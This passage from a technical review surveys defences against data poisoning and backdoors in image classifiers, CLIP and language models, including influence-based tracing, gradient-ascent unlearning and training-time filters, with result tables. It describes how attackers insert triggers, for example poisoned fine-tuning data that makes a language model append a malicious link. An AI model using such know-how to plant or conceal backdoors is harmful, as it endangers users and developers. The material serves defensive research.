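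Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested an attacker who tried to keep the poisons' estimated GAS scores low while making Convex Polytope poisons. Average precision fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. For three of the four pairs of classes, GAS removed only 18% to 36% of the poisons, but that was enough to change the target's label. But this attacker was short of computer memory and had to use fewer stand-in networks, which by itself lowered the attack's success from 78% to 64%. An attacker with better hardware might do more damage. Hammoudeh and Lowd also acknowledge that the method may miss attacks that need only a handful of poisons, and attacks that poison so much of the data (10%, for example) that the poisons no longer stand out. They didn't test gradient matching.

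### Relabelling and distorting the affected image

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned examples can be traced from one misclassified input. It combines influence functions with data augmentation, but augments the misclassified test image instead of the training images.

The program starts with one affected image and calculates every training example's influence on it with EK-FAC. It then gives the image a random new label and distorts it, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and calculates the influence again. For transformation $g_j$, the change for training example $z_i$ is

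$$\Delta_{ij}=\mathcal I\big(z_i,\,g_j(z_{\text{test}})\big)-\mathcal I\big(z_i,\,z_{\text{test}}\big).$$

A poisoned example supported the old label and was linked to the original image, so its score should fall whichever transformation the program applies. A clean example's score may fall under some transformations and rise under others. The program flags an example if its score falls by more than a set threshold under nearly all transformations, usually allowing one exception.

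The new label probably also helps with the low-loss penalty. When the network predicts "dog" for the otter with high confidence, the gradient for "dog" is close to zero and all the influence scores are small. The gradient for "ship" is large and points away from "dog", so examples that trained the network to predict "dog" get strongly negative scores. Many clean pictures of dogs would also get such scores, which may be why the distortions are needed. When Li and colleagues changed only the label, the program found at least 97.5% of the poisons in the attacks with triggers, but at most 6.3% of the images it flagged were poisons. When they changed only the image, it found just 26% of the poisons for one trigger on CIFAR-10.

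They compared the method with five others on a ResNet-18. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for unusual features, the frequency filter looks for artificial patterns, and TRAK and EK-FAC estimate influence. The attacks were BadNets, gradient matching and a frequency trigger, which combines a faint pattern over the whole image with a false label. Poisons made up 1% of the images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they made up 0.7% for BadNets and 0.25% for the other two attacks. Each cell shows the share of poisons found, then precision, which is the share of flagged images that were poisons.

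| Method | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, gradient matching | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, gradient matching | CIFAR-100, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88% / 1.3% | 97% / 1.4% | 88% / 3.6% | 78% / 0.5% | 35% / 0.3% | 83% / 1.3% |
| Activation clustering | 99% / 2.2% | 93% / 2.1% | 95% / 2.2% | 100% / 0.6% | 55% / 0.3% | 96% / 1.6% |
| Frequency filter | 3% / 0.4% | 94% / 10.2% | 72% / 8.0% | 2% / 0.1% | 78% / 1.8% | 86% / 5.3% |
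| TRAK | 71% / 1.4% | 50% / 1.0% | 94% / 1.9% | 97% / 0.5% | 48% / 0.2% | 100% / 1.4% |
| EK-FAC | 100% / 2.9% | 17% / 0.8% | 67% / 2.8% | 97% / 0.9% | 47% / 0.4% | 70% / 3.2% |
| Δ-Influence | 100% / 13.3% | 19% / 3.3% | 99% / 17.6% | 100% / 2.9% | 62% / 2.1% | 97% / 37.3% |

After retraining without the images Δ-Influence flagged, attack success was below 5% in all six tests. Activation clustering and EK-FAC achieved that in three.

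The competing methods with high detection rates also flagged many clean images. Against the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 496 of the 500 poisons but flagged about 22,500 images, nearly half the dataset. Δ-Influence caught all 500 and flagged about 3,800. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, TRAK and plain EK-FAC did no better than picking images at random, which would give 1% precision.

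Δ-Influence discards far more clean images than poisons in most of these tests. On CIFAR-100, it flagged about 4,300 images to find 125 frequency poisons. The loss in accuracy was small, though. Removing the images flagged for gradient matching left accuracy at 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.9% on CIFAR-100, about a percentage point lower than when Li and colleagues removed only the poisons.

The thresholds are hard to set in practice. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds for all the methods using a small validation set, to balance detection against false alarms. This requires some examples already known to be poisoned, which a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

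### Why a fifth of the poisons was enough

Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons in a gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10, but removing those 97 stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisons in this attack matter and that their method finds them. This agrees with the EPIC experiments, in which about 8% of the poisons were responsible for the attack's success.

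The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the program removed about 2,800 clean images along with the 97 poisons, while the second test removed no clean images. Some of those clean images may have helped the attack, for instance by lying close to the target. Removing only the 97 poisons would have shown whether they did. Each result is also an average of three runs, and an attack that still worked 60% of the time would fail in all three about one time in sixteen.

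Backdoors are different, because the network can learn the patch from any patched image. Li and colleagues cite *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) for the finding that retraining without a random half of the poisons leaves even a BadNets backdoor in place. The paper also reports that knowing 80% of the manipulated examples wasn't enough to remove the backdoor when they made up 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 20% would be 100 poisons, and in the film review experiment with DP-SGD, 67 were enough for a backdoor that nearly always worked. The frequency trigger was the hardest to remove in Li and colleagues' tests, because the defender had to find almost every poison.

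### Removing the effect of the flagged examples

Retraining from scratch is the most obvious remedy, but also the slowest. Li and colleagues compared it with four shortcuts, using the images that Δ-Influence had flagged:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (EU) | starts again without the flagged images | removed the attacks, little accuracy lost |
| Continued training (CF) | trains the existing network further on the remaining images | about as good as retraining, and much cheaper |
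| SSD | weakens the parameters that matter most to the flagged images | removed the attacks, but accuracy fell |
| SCRUB | includes gradient ascent on the flagged images | removed the attacks, but accuracy fell |
| BadT | trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the flagged images | did not remove the attacks reliably |

False alarms explain most of the difference. If the program wrongly flags a picture of a cat, retraining loses only that picture, whereas SSD and SCRUB damage the network's ability to recognise cats. With the less precise detectors, SCRUB usually left a network no better than an untrained one, which also removed the attack.

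Failing to identify some of the poisons causes the opposite problem. According to *Potion* (2024), the unlearning methods SCRUB and BadT failed in an earlier benchmark where the defender knew only some of the poisons, and SSD had limited success. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD could remove a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poisons identified, but accuracy dropped significantly. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods degrade rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

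A defender can also try to subtract the estimated influence from the parameters. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) did this for a federated system with one malicious participant. The subtraction took four seconds but reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 84% to 71%. A reference method took 31 minutes and reduced it to 10%. The paper suggests subtraction as a first response, followed by retraining.

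### What the defender needs to know first

Tracing depends on someone noticing an affected input. Li and colleagues argue that this is the minimum a defender needs, since nobody would start an investigation without it. They suggest that defenders could find such inputs through strange behaviour in use, such as a system granting access to a stranger, or through deliberate testing. However, the attack may already have done its damage by the time someone notices.

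A backdoor gives defenders more chances to notice a misclassified input than a targeted attack does, and tracing from several such inputs is more precise. On ImageNette with a BadNets patch, Δ-Influence's precision rose from 49% with one affected image to 67% with five. With one image, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.8% and left clean accuracy at 79.7%. Plain EK-FAC also removed the attack, but left clean accuracy at 68.7%.

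Targeted poisoning may affect only one image, and its misclassification looks like any other mistake. A network with 92% accuracy makes 800 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the defender would have to determine which, if any, came from an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ranking of test inputs addresses this, but the computation required grows with the product of the numbers of parameters, training examples, saved checkpoints and test inputs. They suggest a quick first pass using only the final network, followed by a full analysis of the most suspicious tenth.

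Tracing poisoned examples from a known poison in the training data is less reliable than tracing them from an affected test image. When Li and colleagues started from a gradient matching poison, the defence worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded every time. The CIFAR-10 failure fits the EPIC finding that the gradients of effective poisons have little in common.

Tracing poisoned examples from a single misclassified image takes little compute for small networks. Li and colleagues found the gradient-matching poisons in ImageNette in about half an hour on one GPU.

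### Larger models

Storing a gradient for every training example becomes impractical when a model has billions of parameters, so recent methods compress the gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) used compression to trace influence in a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a much smaller model, EK-FAC was more accurate but orders of magnitude slower.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then tested whether they could use gradients to trace harmful answers back to insecure code, using models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on that code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 87% of the time in one model, but only 60% in another, compared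 with 50% for guessing. Unlike this insecure code, an attacker's poisons might be designed to evade such a search.

Methods based on parameter gradients have done poorly at tracing backdoor examples in large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained the trigger "TY". Starting from one triggered prompt, they ranked the training examples by influence. With the influence function, only 3% to 5% of the top 100 examples were poisoned, which is no better than chance. The best of the other methods based on parameter gradients reached 10%. Normalising TracIn's gradients helped considerably in a separate test with openly harmful training examples, but hardly at all with the backdoor.

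The paper's own method, RepT, compares examples without using parameter gradients. It uses the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how that representation would have to change to produce the first word of the response. With RepT, at least 99.9% of the 100 top-ranked examples were poisons. In the test with harmful examples, RepT took 22 minutes on a seven-billion-parameter model, while the influence function took 20 hours. On a model ten times that size, RepT took five hours and the influence function ran out of memory.

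This backdoor may have been easy for RepT to trace because the test prompt and every poisoned example began with the same word, which would make their representations similar. A search for similar representations might miss poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger, such as those made by Sleeper Agent.

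## Can a model unlearn a backdoor through gradient ascent or fine-tuning on augmented data?

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples still has to undo their effect, and retraining without them can leave a backdoor in place, as *Potion* also points out. Gradient ascent makes use of the identified poisons instead of discarding them, by reversing the usual training step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x_{\text{poison}},y_{\text{poison}}).$$

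Each step of gradient ascent on poisoned images makes the network less likely to give a triggered image the attacker's label. If all the poisons share a trigger, unlearning a few of them might be enough. A defender who has some clean images but no poisons can fine-tune the network on the clean images, usually with augmentation.

### A loss floor that exposes backdoor examples

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training procedure that finds poisons and unlearns them. The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know whether the dataset contains poisons.

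The method relies on networks learning triggers quickly. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster in every case. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data, when the network was still far from having learned the clean images. A trigger always comes with the same label, which makes it much easier to learn than the appearance of a class such as horses.

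Simply removing low-loss images after a few passes doesn't work. Some poisons still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisons. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. For the first 20 passes, Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore stops the loss on clean images from falling very far, by minimising

$$\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\,\big],\qquad \gamma=0.5,$$

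where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Above 0.5, the network trains normally. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, so clean images hover around that level.

Li and colleagues say that backdoor examples escape this floor because their loss falls so fast. They probably stay below it because the gradient that should push their loss back up is too small. If a few large steps take the loss past the floor and make the model nearly certain of the poisons' labels, that gradient is almost zero. The same effect causes the low-loss penalty in influence estimates.

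After 20 passes, the program sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. When 10% of the images had a BadNets patch, every image it set aside was poisoned. Without the floor, only 26% were. Finding the poisoned images added about four minutes to a 40-minute training run.

### Unlearning the trigger from 1% of the data

The network next trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes to regain accuracy. In the last 20 passes, it minimises the loss on most of the images while maximising it on the suspects:

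$$\mathbb E_{\text{rest}}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\text{suspects}}[\ell].$$

If the dataset contains 5,000 poisons, 4,500 of them are still in the first term and continue to train the backdoor into the model. But the 500 suspected poisons carry the same trigger, so unlearning them weakens the general link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after this defence, by the share of images poisoned. Trojan's trigger is designed to activate particular neurons strongly. Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole image, Dynamic uses a different trigger for each image, and SIG adds faint stripes without changing the label. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time, except SIG (62%) and the clean-label backdoor (54%) with 1% of the images poisoned.

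| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 3.2% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend | 8.6% | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic | 13.4% | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |
| SIG | under 0.1% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Li and colleagues also tested four attacks that manipulate the network's features, with 10% of the images poisoned. The defence kept the success rate of three attacks to about 5% or less. The fourth, which builds its trigger from ordinary image content, still succeeded 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that Blend is hard to remove for a similar reason, because clean images can contain patterns like its trigger.

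Gradient ascent on the 500 suspect images worked much better than retraining without them. When Li and colleagues discarded those images and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Retraining without 10,000 suspect images still left the success rate at 11%. Adding noise to the pixels of those 10,000 images, a form of augmentation, left it at 58%.

The paper's abstract says that the resulting networks perform as well as networks trained on purely clean data. Their accuracy averaged 84.8% over the ten attacks, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clean data without the defence. Most of that gap comes from the poisoning, since undefended networks trained on poisoned data averaged 83.6%. On clean data the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether an attack has occurred. The comparison with undefended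 networks slightly favours the defence, because it used crops, flips and cutout during the middle 60 passes and the undefended networks used no augmentation.

### Poisons that the network doesn't learn quickly

Li and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect and disrupt, but their results don't consistently show this. The network took longer to learn SIG and two of the feature attacks than the others, yet the defence reduced the success rates of all three to 0.1% or less. The network learned Blend and Dynamic within two passes, and those were among the hardest to remove. A backdoor therefore doesn't escape the defence just because the network learns it more slowly than a BadNets patch. The defence needs only 500 suspect images, so for a backdoor to escape, the network would have to learn nearly all the poisoned images no faster than the easiest clean ones.

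Poisons made by gradient matching should meet that condition. They have no trigger for the network to learn as a shortcut, and their training loss was unusually high in the Friendly Noise experiments. The program would probably set aside 500 easy clean images instead. Even if it set aside a few of the poisons, unlearning them might not undo the effect of the others, because the effective poisons' gradients have little in common. The program should also miss Sleeper Agent's poisons, since the trigger never appears in the training data.

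Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the poisons' loss high. They say it isn't clear how to do that without controlling the training, and leave the question for future work. Gradient matching, published a year earlier, arguably comes close to doing so by changing only the images.

### When the defender knows every poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) gave the defender all the poisons, so the defender did not have to find them. The paper tested eight unlearning methods, each limited to 10% of the computation used in the original training, because a method that needs as much computation as retraining would be pointless.

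The main image test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 750 images (1.5%) poisoned by gradient matching. The text test used GPT-2 (355 million parameters), fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews, some altered so that a trigger word controlled the answer. None of the methods matched retraining in both clean accuracy and removal of the attack.

Gradient ascent was more useful than the paper's title suggests. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that it reduced the effect of gradient matching on ResNet-18, but did not help similarly on GPT-2. Continued training on the remaining images preserved accuracy but typically left targeted attacks in place. This conflicts with the Δ-Influence experiments, in which continued training worked about as well as retraining. The results may differ because the defender in those experiments removed thousands of clean images along with the poisons. The limit on computation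 may have mattered too.

Gradient ascent failed against poisons designed to lower overall accuracy. With 750 such poisons, the network's accuracy was 81.7%. Continued training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, while gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing. Accuracy collapsed partly because the loss has no upper limit and the last-layer gradient grows as the network becomes less confident in the label. Ascent therefore starts slowly, speeds up and never converges, so the defender has to stop it at the right moment.

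A third test measured traces that the poisons leave without affecting the network's predictions. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to 750 training images, recorded the noise, and measured how strongly the trained network's gradients at the original images correlated with it. The score averages zero for a network that never saw the noisy images. Its magnitude was 0.35 before unlearning and 0.23 after one of the methods, a noisy form of continued training, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods had appeared to work on a standard privacy test, which checks for unusually low loss on the deleted images.

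They propose two reasons for the failures. In simple models trained on a ResNet-18's features, removing poisons required a much larger change in the parameters than removing the same number of random clean images. In a linear model, the required change was also nearly at right angles to the gradients of clean images. Training on clean images, however long it lasted, would then hardly move the parameters in the right direction, and the defender would have to use gradients from the poisons themselves. This favours gradient ascent, provided the defender can control it. Nobody has confirmed that the same geometry holds when all the layers are trained.

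*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, also assumes that the defender has identified the poisons. It reports that success varies significantly with the attack's type and setting.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Gradient ascent did better in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025), which studied CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions and classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. Abdelraheem and colleagues inserted backdoors by fine-tuning public CLIP models on 500,000 image-caption pairs, some of them poisoned. The defender then had 1,500 examples with the true trigger.

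They compared gradient ascent with their own method, TBAR, which first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model, with parameters $\theta_b$, on triggered examples that have the attacker's label. This gives new parameters $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two is an estimate of the direction in which the backdoor lies, and the defender moves the original model the opposite way:

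$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{clean}}=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau.$$

The defender tries different values of $\alpha$ and chooses one with the help of a small validation set.

If the fine-tuning is a single gradient step, then $\hat\tau=-\eta\nabla\mathcal L$, and subtracting $\alpha\hat\tau$ is gradient ascent with step size $\alpha\eta$. The methods differ only over many steps. Gradient ascent computes each new gradient on an increasingly degraded model, whereas TBAR computes all its gradients while the model still works and then moves along one fixed line.

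The table shows attack success for the larger of two CLIP models, with clean accuracy on ImageNet in brackets. WaNet slightly warps the image, and BadCLIP adds a patch optimised against CLIP. CleanCLIP is a defence that uses only clean data.

| Treatment | Data used | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.9% (74.9%) | 99.9% (74.8%) | 99.8% (74.8%) | 100% (74.8%) |
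| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100,000 clean pairs | 58.0% (69.7%) | 14.3% (69.3%) | 37.7% (70.7%) | 93.3% (71.2%) |
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean pairs | 1.4% (69.0%) | 0.3% (69.3%) | 0.1% (70.6%) | 73.6% (70.6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 1,500 triggered pairs | 0.0% (74.1%) | 0.0% (73.4%) | 0.0% (73.2%) | 0.0% (73.2%) |
| TBAR | 1,500 triggered pairs | 0.1% (74.2%) | 0.2% (74.3%) | 0.2% (74.1%) | 0.1% (72.7%) |
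| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | clean images | 49.3% (74.4%) | 99.9% (74.8%) | 0.0% (74.1%) | not possible |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | clean images | 15.3% (74.3%) | 1.2% (73.7%) | 0.0% (74.4%) | not possible |

Given the true trigger, gradient ascent and TBAR both removed every backdoor and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. On the smaller model, gradient ascent left BadNets with a success rate of 8%, compared with 0.4% for TBAR. The main difference was that TBAR was more stable. One or two passes of gradient ascent could match it, but further passes often reduced clean accuracy sharply.

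In practice, a defender seldom has the trigger, so the last two rows use copies reconstructed by DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model treat all images alike. Gradient ascent worked poorly with these imperfect copies. TBAR did better, although BadNets still succeeded 15% of the time, and DECREE can't detect BadCLIP. Li and colleagues had more success with gradient ascent on a small network. Using 500 clean images and another trigger-reconstruction method, Neural Cleanse, they reduced the success rates of BadNets, Trojan, Blend and SIG to between 0.1% and 5.3%. Accuracy fell by up to about four points.

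Abdelraheem and colleagues argue that the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities correspond to nearly separate directions in parameter space, so removing one barely affects the other. As evidence, they calculated a BadNets direction from one CLIP model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from another trained on photographs of scenes. The two models shared a trigger but had different target labels. Attack success on the second model fell from 91% to 1%, and its accuracy fell by about five points. The direction therefore seems to represent the trigger more than its link to one label.

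### Ascent can move the trigger to another class

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the network now ignores the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, argue that gradient ascent can give the trigger a new target, a problem they call trigger shifting. For a poison with the attacker's label $y^*$, one step of ascent changes the network's scores $z$ in proportion to the gradient:

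$$\Delta z_{y^*}\propto-(1-p_{y^*}),\qquad \Delta z_k\propto p_k\quad(k\neq y^*).$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose a network gives an image of an airplane with a patch the probabilities 98% cat, 1.5% dog and 0.5% airplane. Ascent raises the score for "dog" three times as much as the score for "airplane". If "dog" is the second most probable class for most patched images, the network may learn to classify patched images as dogs.

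Attack success counts only predictions of the attacker's original label, so it wouldn't reveal the change. Chapagain and colleagues therefore add the trigger to every test input and measure how many the model still labels correctly. They compare this triggered accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data.

Their own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same prediction with and without the trigger. It also keeps the model's internal representations of the two inputs similar and its parameters close to their starting values. They tested it on five language models, three text classification tasks and three backdoors, and used a separate program to find the poisoned examples and estimate the trigger.

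One result illustrates the problem well. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. A rival method called negative preference optimisation, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, left only 6% of triggered reviews from the other class with the attacker's label. TICU left 20%, which looks much worse. Yet triggered accuracy was 67% for the rival, 79% for TICU and 79% for the retrained model. If the two classes are equally common, the rival must have classified only about 40% of the triggered reviews from the attacker's class correctly. The trigger had begun to push reviews towards the opposite label. (The rival's triggered accuracy varied by about 14 points between runs, so this didn't happen equally every time.)

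The paper gives less direct evidence about gradient ascent. It compares TICU only with the best rival in each setting, which was never plain gradient ascent. TICU did best in 30 of 45 settings. In the worst setting, triggered accuracy was 47% for TICU and 46% for the best rival, compared with 79% after retraining. The paper cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues for the discovery of trigger shifting.

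Trigger shifting could also affect the results for images. Li et al. and Abdelraheem et al. report attack success and clean accuracy, but attack success can be low and clean accuracy high while triggered images are still misclassified.

### Do different attacks explain the disagreement?

The success of gradient ascent doesn't depend only on whether the poisons share a trigger, as they do in backdoor attacks but not in targeted poisoning. A shared trigger could explain why ascent works in Anti-Backdoor Learning, which has to generalise from 500 poisons to thousands of others. But in the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues, ascent helped against gradient matching, which has no trigger, and failed on GPT-2, where the poisons shared a trigger word.

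Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that size and pretraining explain the difference, because larger pretrained models seem to keep different abilities in more separate directions. Their larger CLIP model did retain more of its accuracy, but GPT-2 is also pretrained and many times larger than the ResNet-18 on which ascent worked.

Differences in procedure probably matter at least as much. Anti-Backdoor Learning limits the damage by training on ordinary images during the ascent and using a very small step size. In the CLIP experiments, the result depends heavily on when the ascent stops. The studies also define success differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues require a method to match retraining, whereas the other two mainly compare attack success and accuracy with those of rival defences. Separating these explanations would require running the same attack on the same model under both procedures,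 which no experiment has yet done.

### Backdoors that survive unlearning, or need it

A network may also respond to patterns other than the trigger that the defender removed. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) used knowledge of the trigger to unlearn backdoors in image classifiers, which reduced the trigger's success rate to about chance. Alternative triggers, optimised to produce the attacker's label, still worked well, especially when they could change each pixel by more than 8/255. Some of their success may have little to do with the backdoor, since small optimised changes can also fool networks trained on clean data. A fair test would compare these results with those of the same search on a network that never had a backdoor.

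Unlearning can even activate an attack. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, and developers may use unlearning to comply. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues described an attacker who inserts training examples that together have almost no effect, then activates the attack by asking the developer to remove some of them.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) showed that an attacker can activate a backdoor by asking for clean images to be unlearned. The attacker first adds a nearly invisible trigger to some images of the target class and some of other classes, all with their correct labels. Because the trigger appears with several labels, the network links it only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the developer to unlearn clean images from the other classes, which weakens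 the competing links and leaves the trigger's link to the target class.

With about 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 28% of the time before unlearning and 79% after gradient ascent. Another method, Fisher forgetting, raised it to 93%. Gradient ascent also lowered accuracy on the forgotten images from 79% to 4%, so the network assigned most of them to other classes, which may account for part of the increase. Filtering the deletion requests for poisons wouldn't help. Anti-Backdoor Learning is less exposed to this attack because the defender's program selects what to unlearn without outside requests.

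### Repairing a model with clean images

Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither its training data nor any triggered examples, but they can still fine-tune it on their own clean images. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) looked for augmentations that would make this fine-tuning effective against backdoors. The defender fine-tunes the model for five passes on 10,000 altered clean images, then alters every input when the model is in use. The fine-tuning weakens the backdoor and trains the model to handle altered images, while altering the inputs disturbs the trigger.

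Qiu and colleagues tried 71 image transformations on three backdoored models and kept only those that left accuracy above 70% on each. They ranked the transformations they kept by how much each reduced attack success without fine-tuning. The best one randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image. It reduced attack success from 99% to 58% on average, but only to 87% when the trigger was a faint watermark covering the whole image.

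The final method uses the six best transformations for fine-tuning and three of them at test time. Two of these three are median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so remove small irregularities. The third is the random shift, rotation and rescaling. Qiu and colleagues report that combining fine-tuning with test-time transformation reduced attack success to very small values on the three attacks used in the search, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. When they transformed only the test inputs, even with all six transformations, two of those attacks still had high success rates. They report that the full method also worked on five further attacks and outperformed five earlier defences.

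The drawback is that this takes a lot of clean data. Ten thousand images are a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 90% of the 11,070 training images in the celebrity dataset also used in the experiments. A defender with that many trustworthy images could often train a new model instead.

Neural attention distillation can be applied to a finished model. It fine-tunes the backdoored network on clean images while training it to imitate a teacher network. Li and colleagues compared it with Anti-Backdoor Learning on the same ten attacks. They gave distillation 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 clean images), with crops, flips and cutout, and it reduced the attacks' average success rate to 20%, with 80.4% accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the success rate to 7.7%, with 84.8% accuracy, and used no clean data. But it requires the poisoned training set and control of the training, which someone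 with only a finished model doesn't have.

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method designed for defenders with few clean images. The method uses mixup and adjusts masks that control how active each neuron is, without the slow search for a trigger that many other repairs require. The masks probably account for much of the repair, since mixup alone only partly erased a BadNets patch in the earlier experiments.

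Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP in 2023 as a defence for CLIP. It fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs, and also trains it to give similar features to each image or caption and an augmented copy of it. This trains the model to rely on the content of each image and caption separately, which weakens the association between a patch and the attacker's caption.

In tests by Abdelraheem and colleagues, BadNets succeeded 58% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning but 1.4% after CleanCLIP with its additional training, although both methods used the same number of clean pairs and left the larger model with nearly the same accuracy. Both lowered accuracy by about four to six points on that model and about ten on the smaller one, probably because the model forgets some of its original training. BadCLIP still succeeded 74% of the time after CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs. Gradient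 ascent removed that attack with 1,500 triggered pairs, which a defender could make only after discovering the trigger.

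## Do these methods protect language models?

Most of the evidence above comes from small image classifiers. Many developers now fine-tune a large language model on a few thousand questions and answers, often collected by other people. An attacker who contributes some of those examples can insert a backdoor, just as they could in an image dataset. Researchers have built gradient filters and tried rewriting the training text to prevent this, but they have tested both methods on a narrow range of attacks.

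### How attackers poison text

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give a typical example of a backdoored language model in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. A user asks which country borders Slovakia and adds the meaningless words "tq cf mn bb". The model correctly answers "Hungary", then tells the user to click on a malicious link. Without those words, it gives only the answer.

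To insert this backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to 10% of the training questions and puts the sentence about the link after their correct answers. In an attack called AddSent, the trigger is an ordinary sentence, such as "I watch this 3D movie". CBA puts one trigger word in the instruction and another in the question, and the backdoor activates only when both are present. StyleBkd rewrites the whole input in the style of the Bible, so there is no particular word for a filter to find.

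Text differs from images in ways that affect both attack and defence. An attacker can change a pixel by 3% without anyone noticing. Words are discrete, however, so every change is readable and poisons are much harder to optimise with gradients. On the other hand, a language model produces a sequence of words instead of one label, so a poisoned answer can be both correct and harmful.

Clean-label attacks are possible too, at least on text classifiers. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) inserted the word "cf" into film reviews. The attack worked every time with fewer than 300 falsely labelled poisons, but it took almost 3,000 when the labels were correct. Replacing a few words in the review before inserting "cf", so that a classifier misjudged it, reduced that number to about a fifth.

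### Clustering gradients with GraCeFul

Wu and colleagues' filter, GraCeFul, runs before fine-tuning. It calculates each example's gradient at the model's output layer, which turns the internal representation into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, this gradient is a grid of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers.

The program applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the coarsest 1/64 of these patterns and compresses them to 32 numbers per example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by the angles between their lists of numbers and deletes the smaller cluster.

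Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had found that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks when learning is measured in terms of such frequencies. But the transform may serve mainly as compression. Coarse patterns are meaningful in a photograph because neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring entries in a model's vocabulary often aren't. Wu and colleagues varied the layer and the clustering method, but didn't test the filter without the transform.

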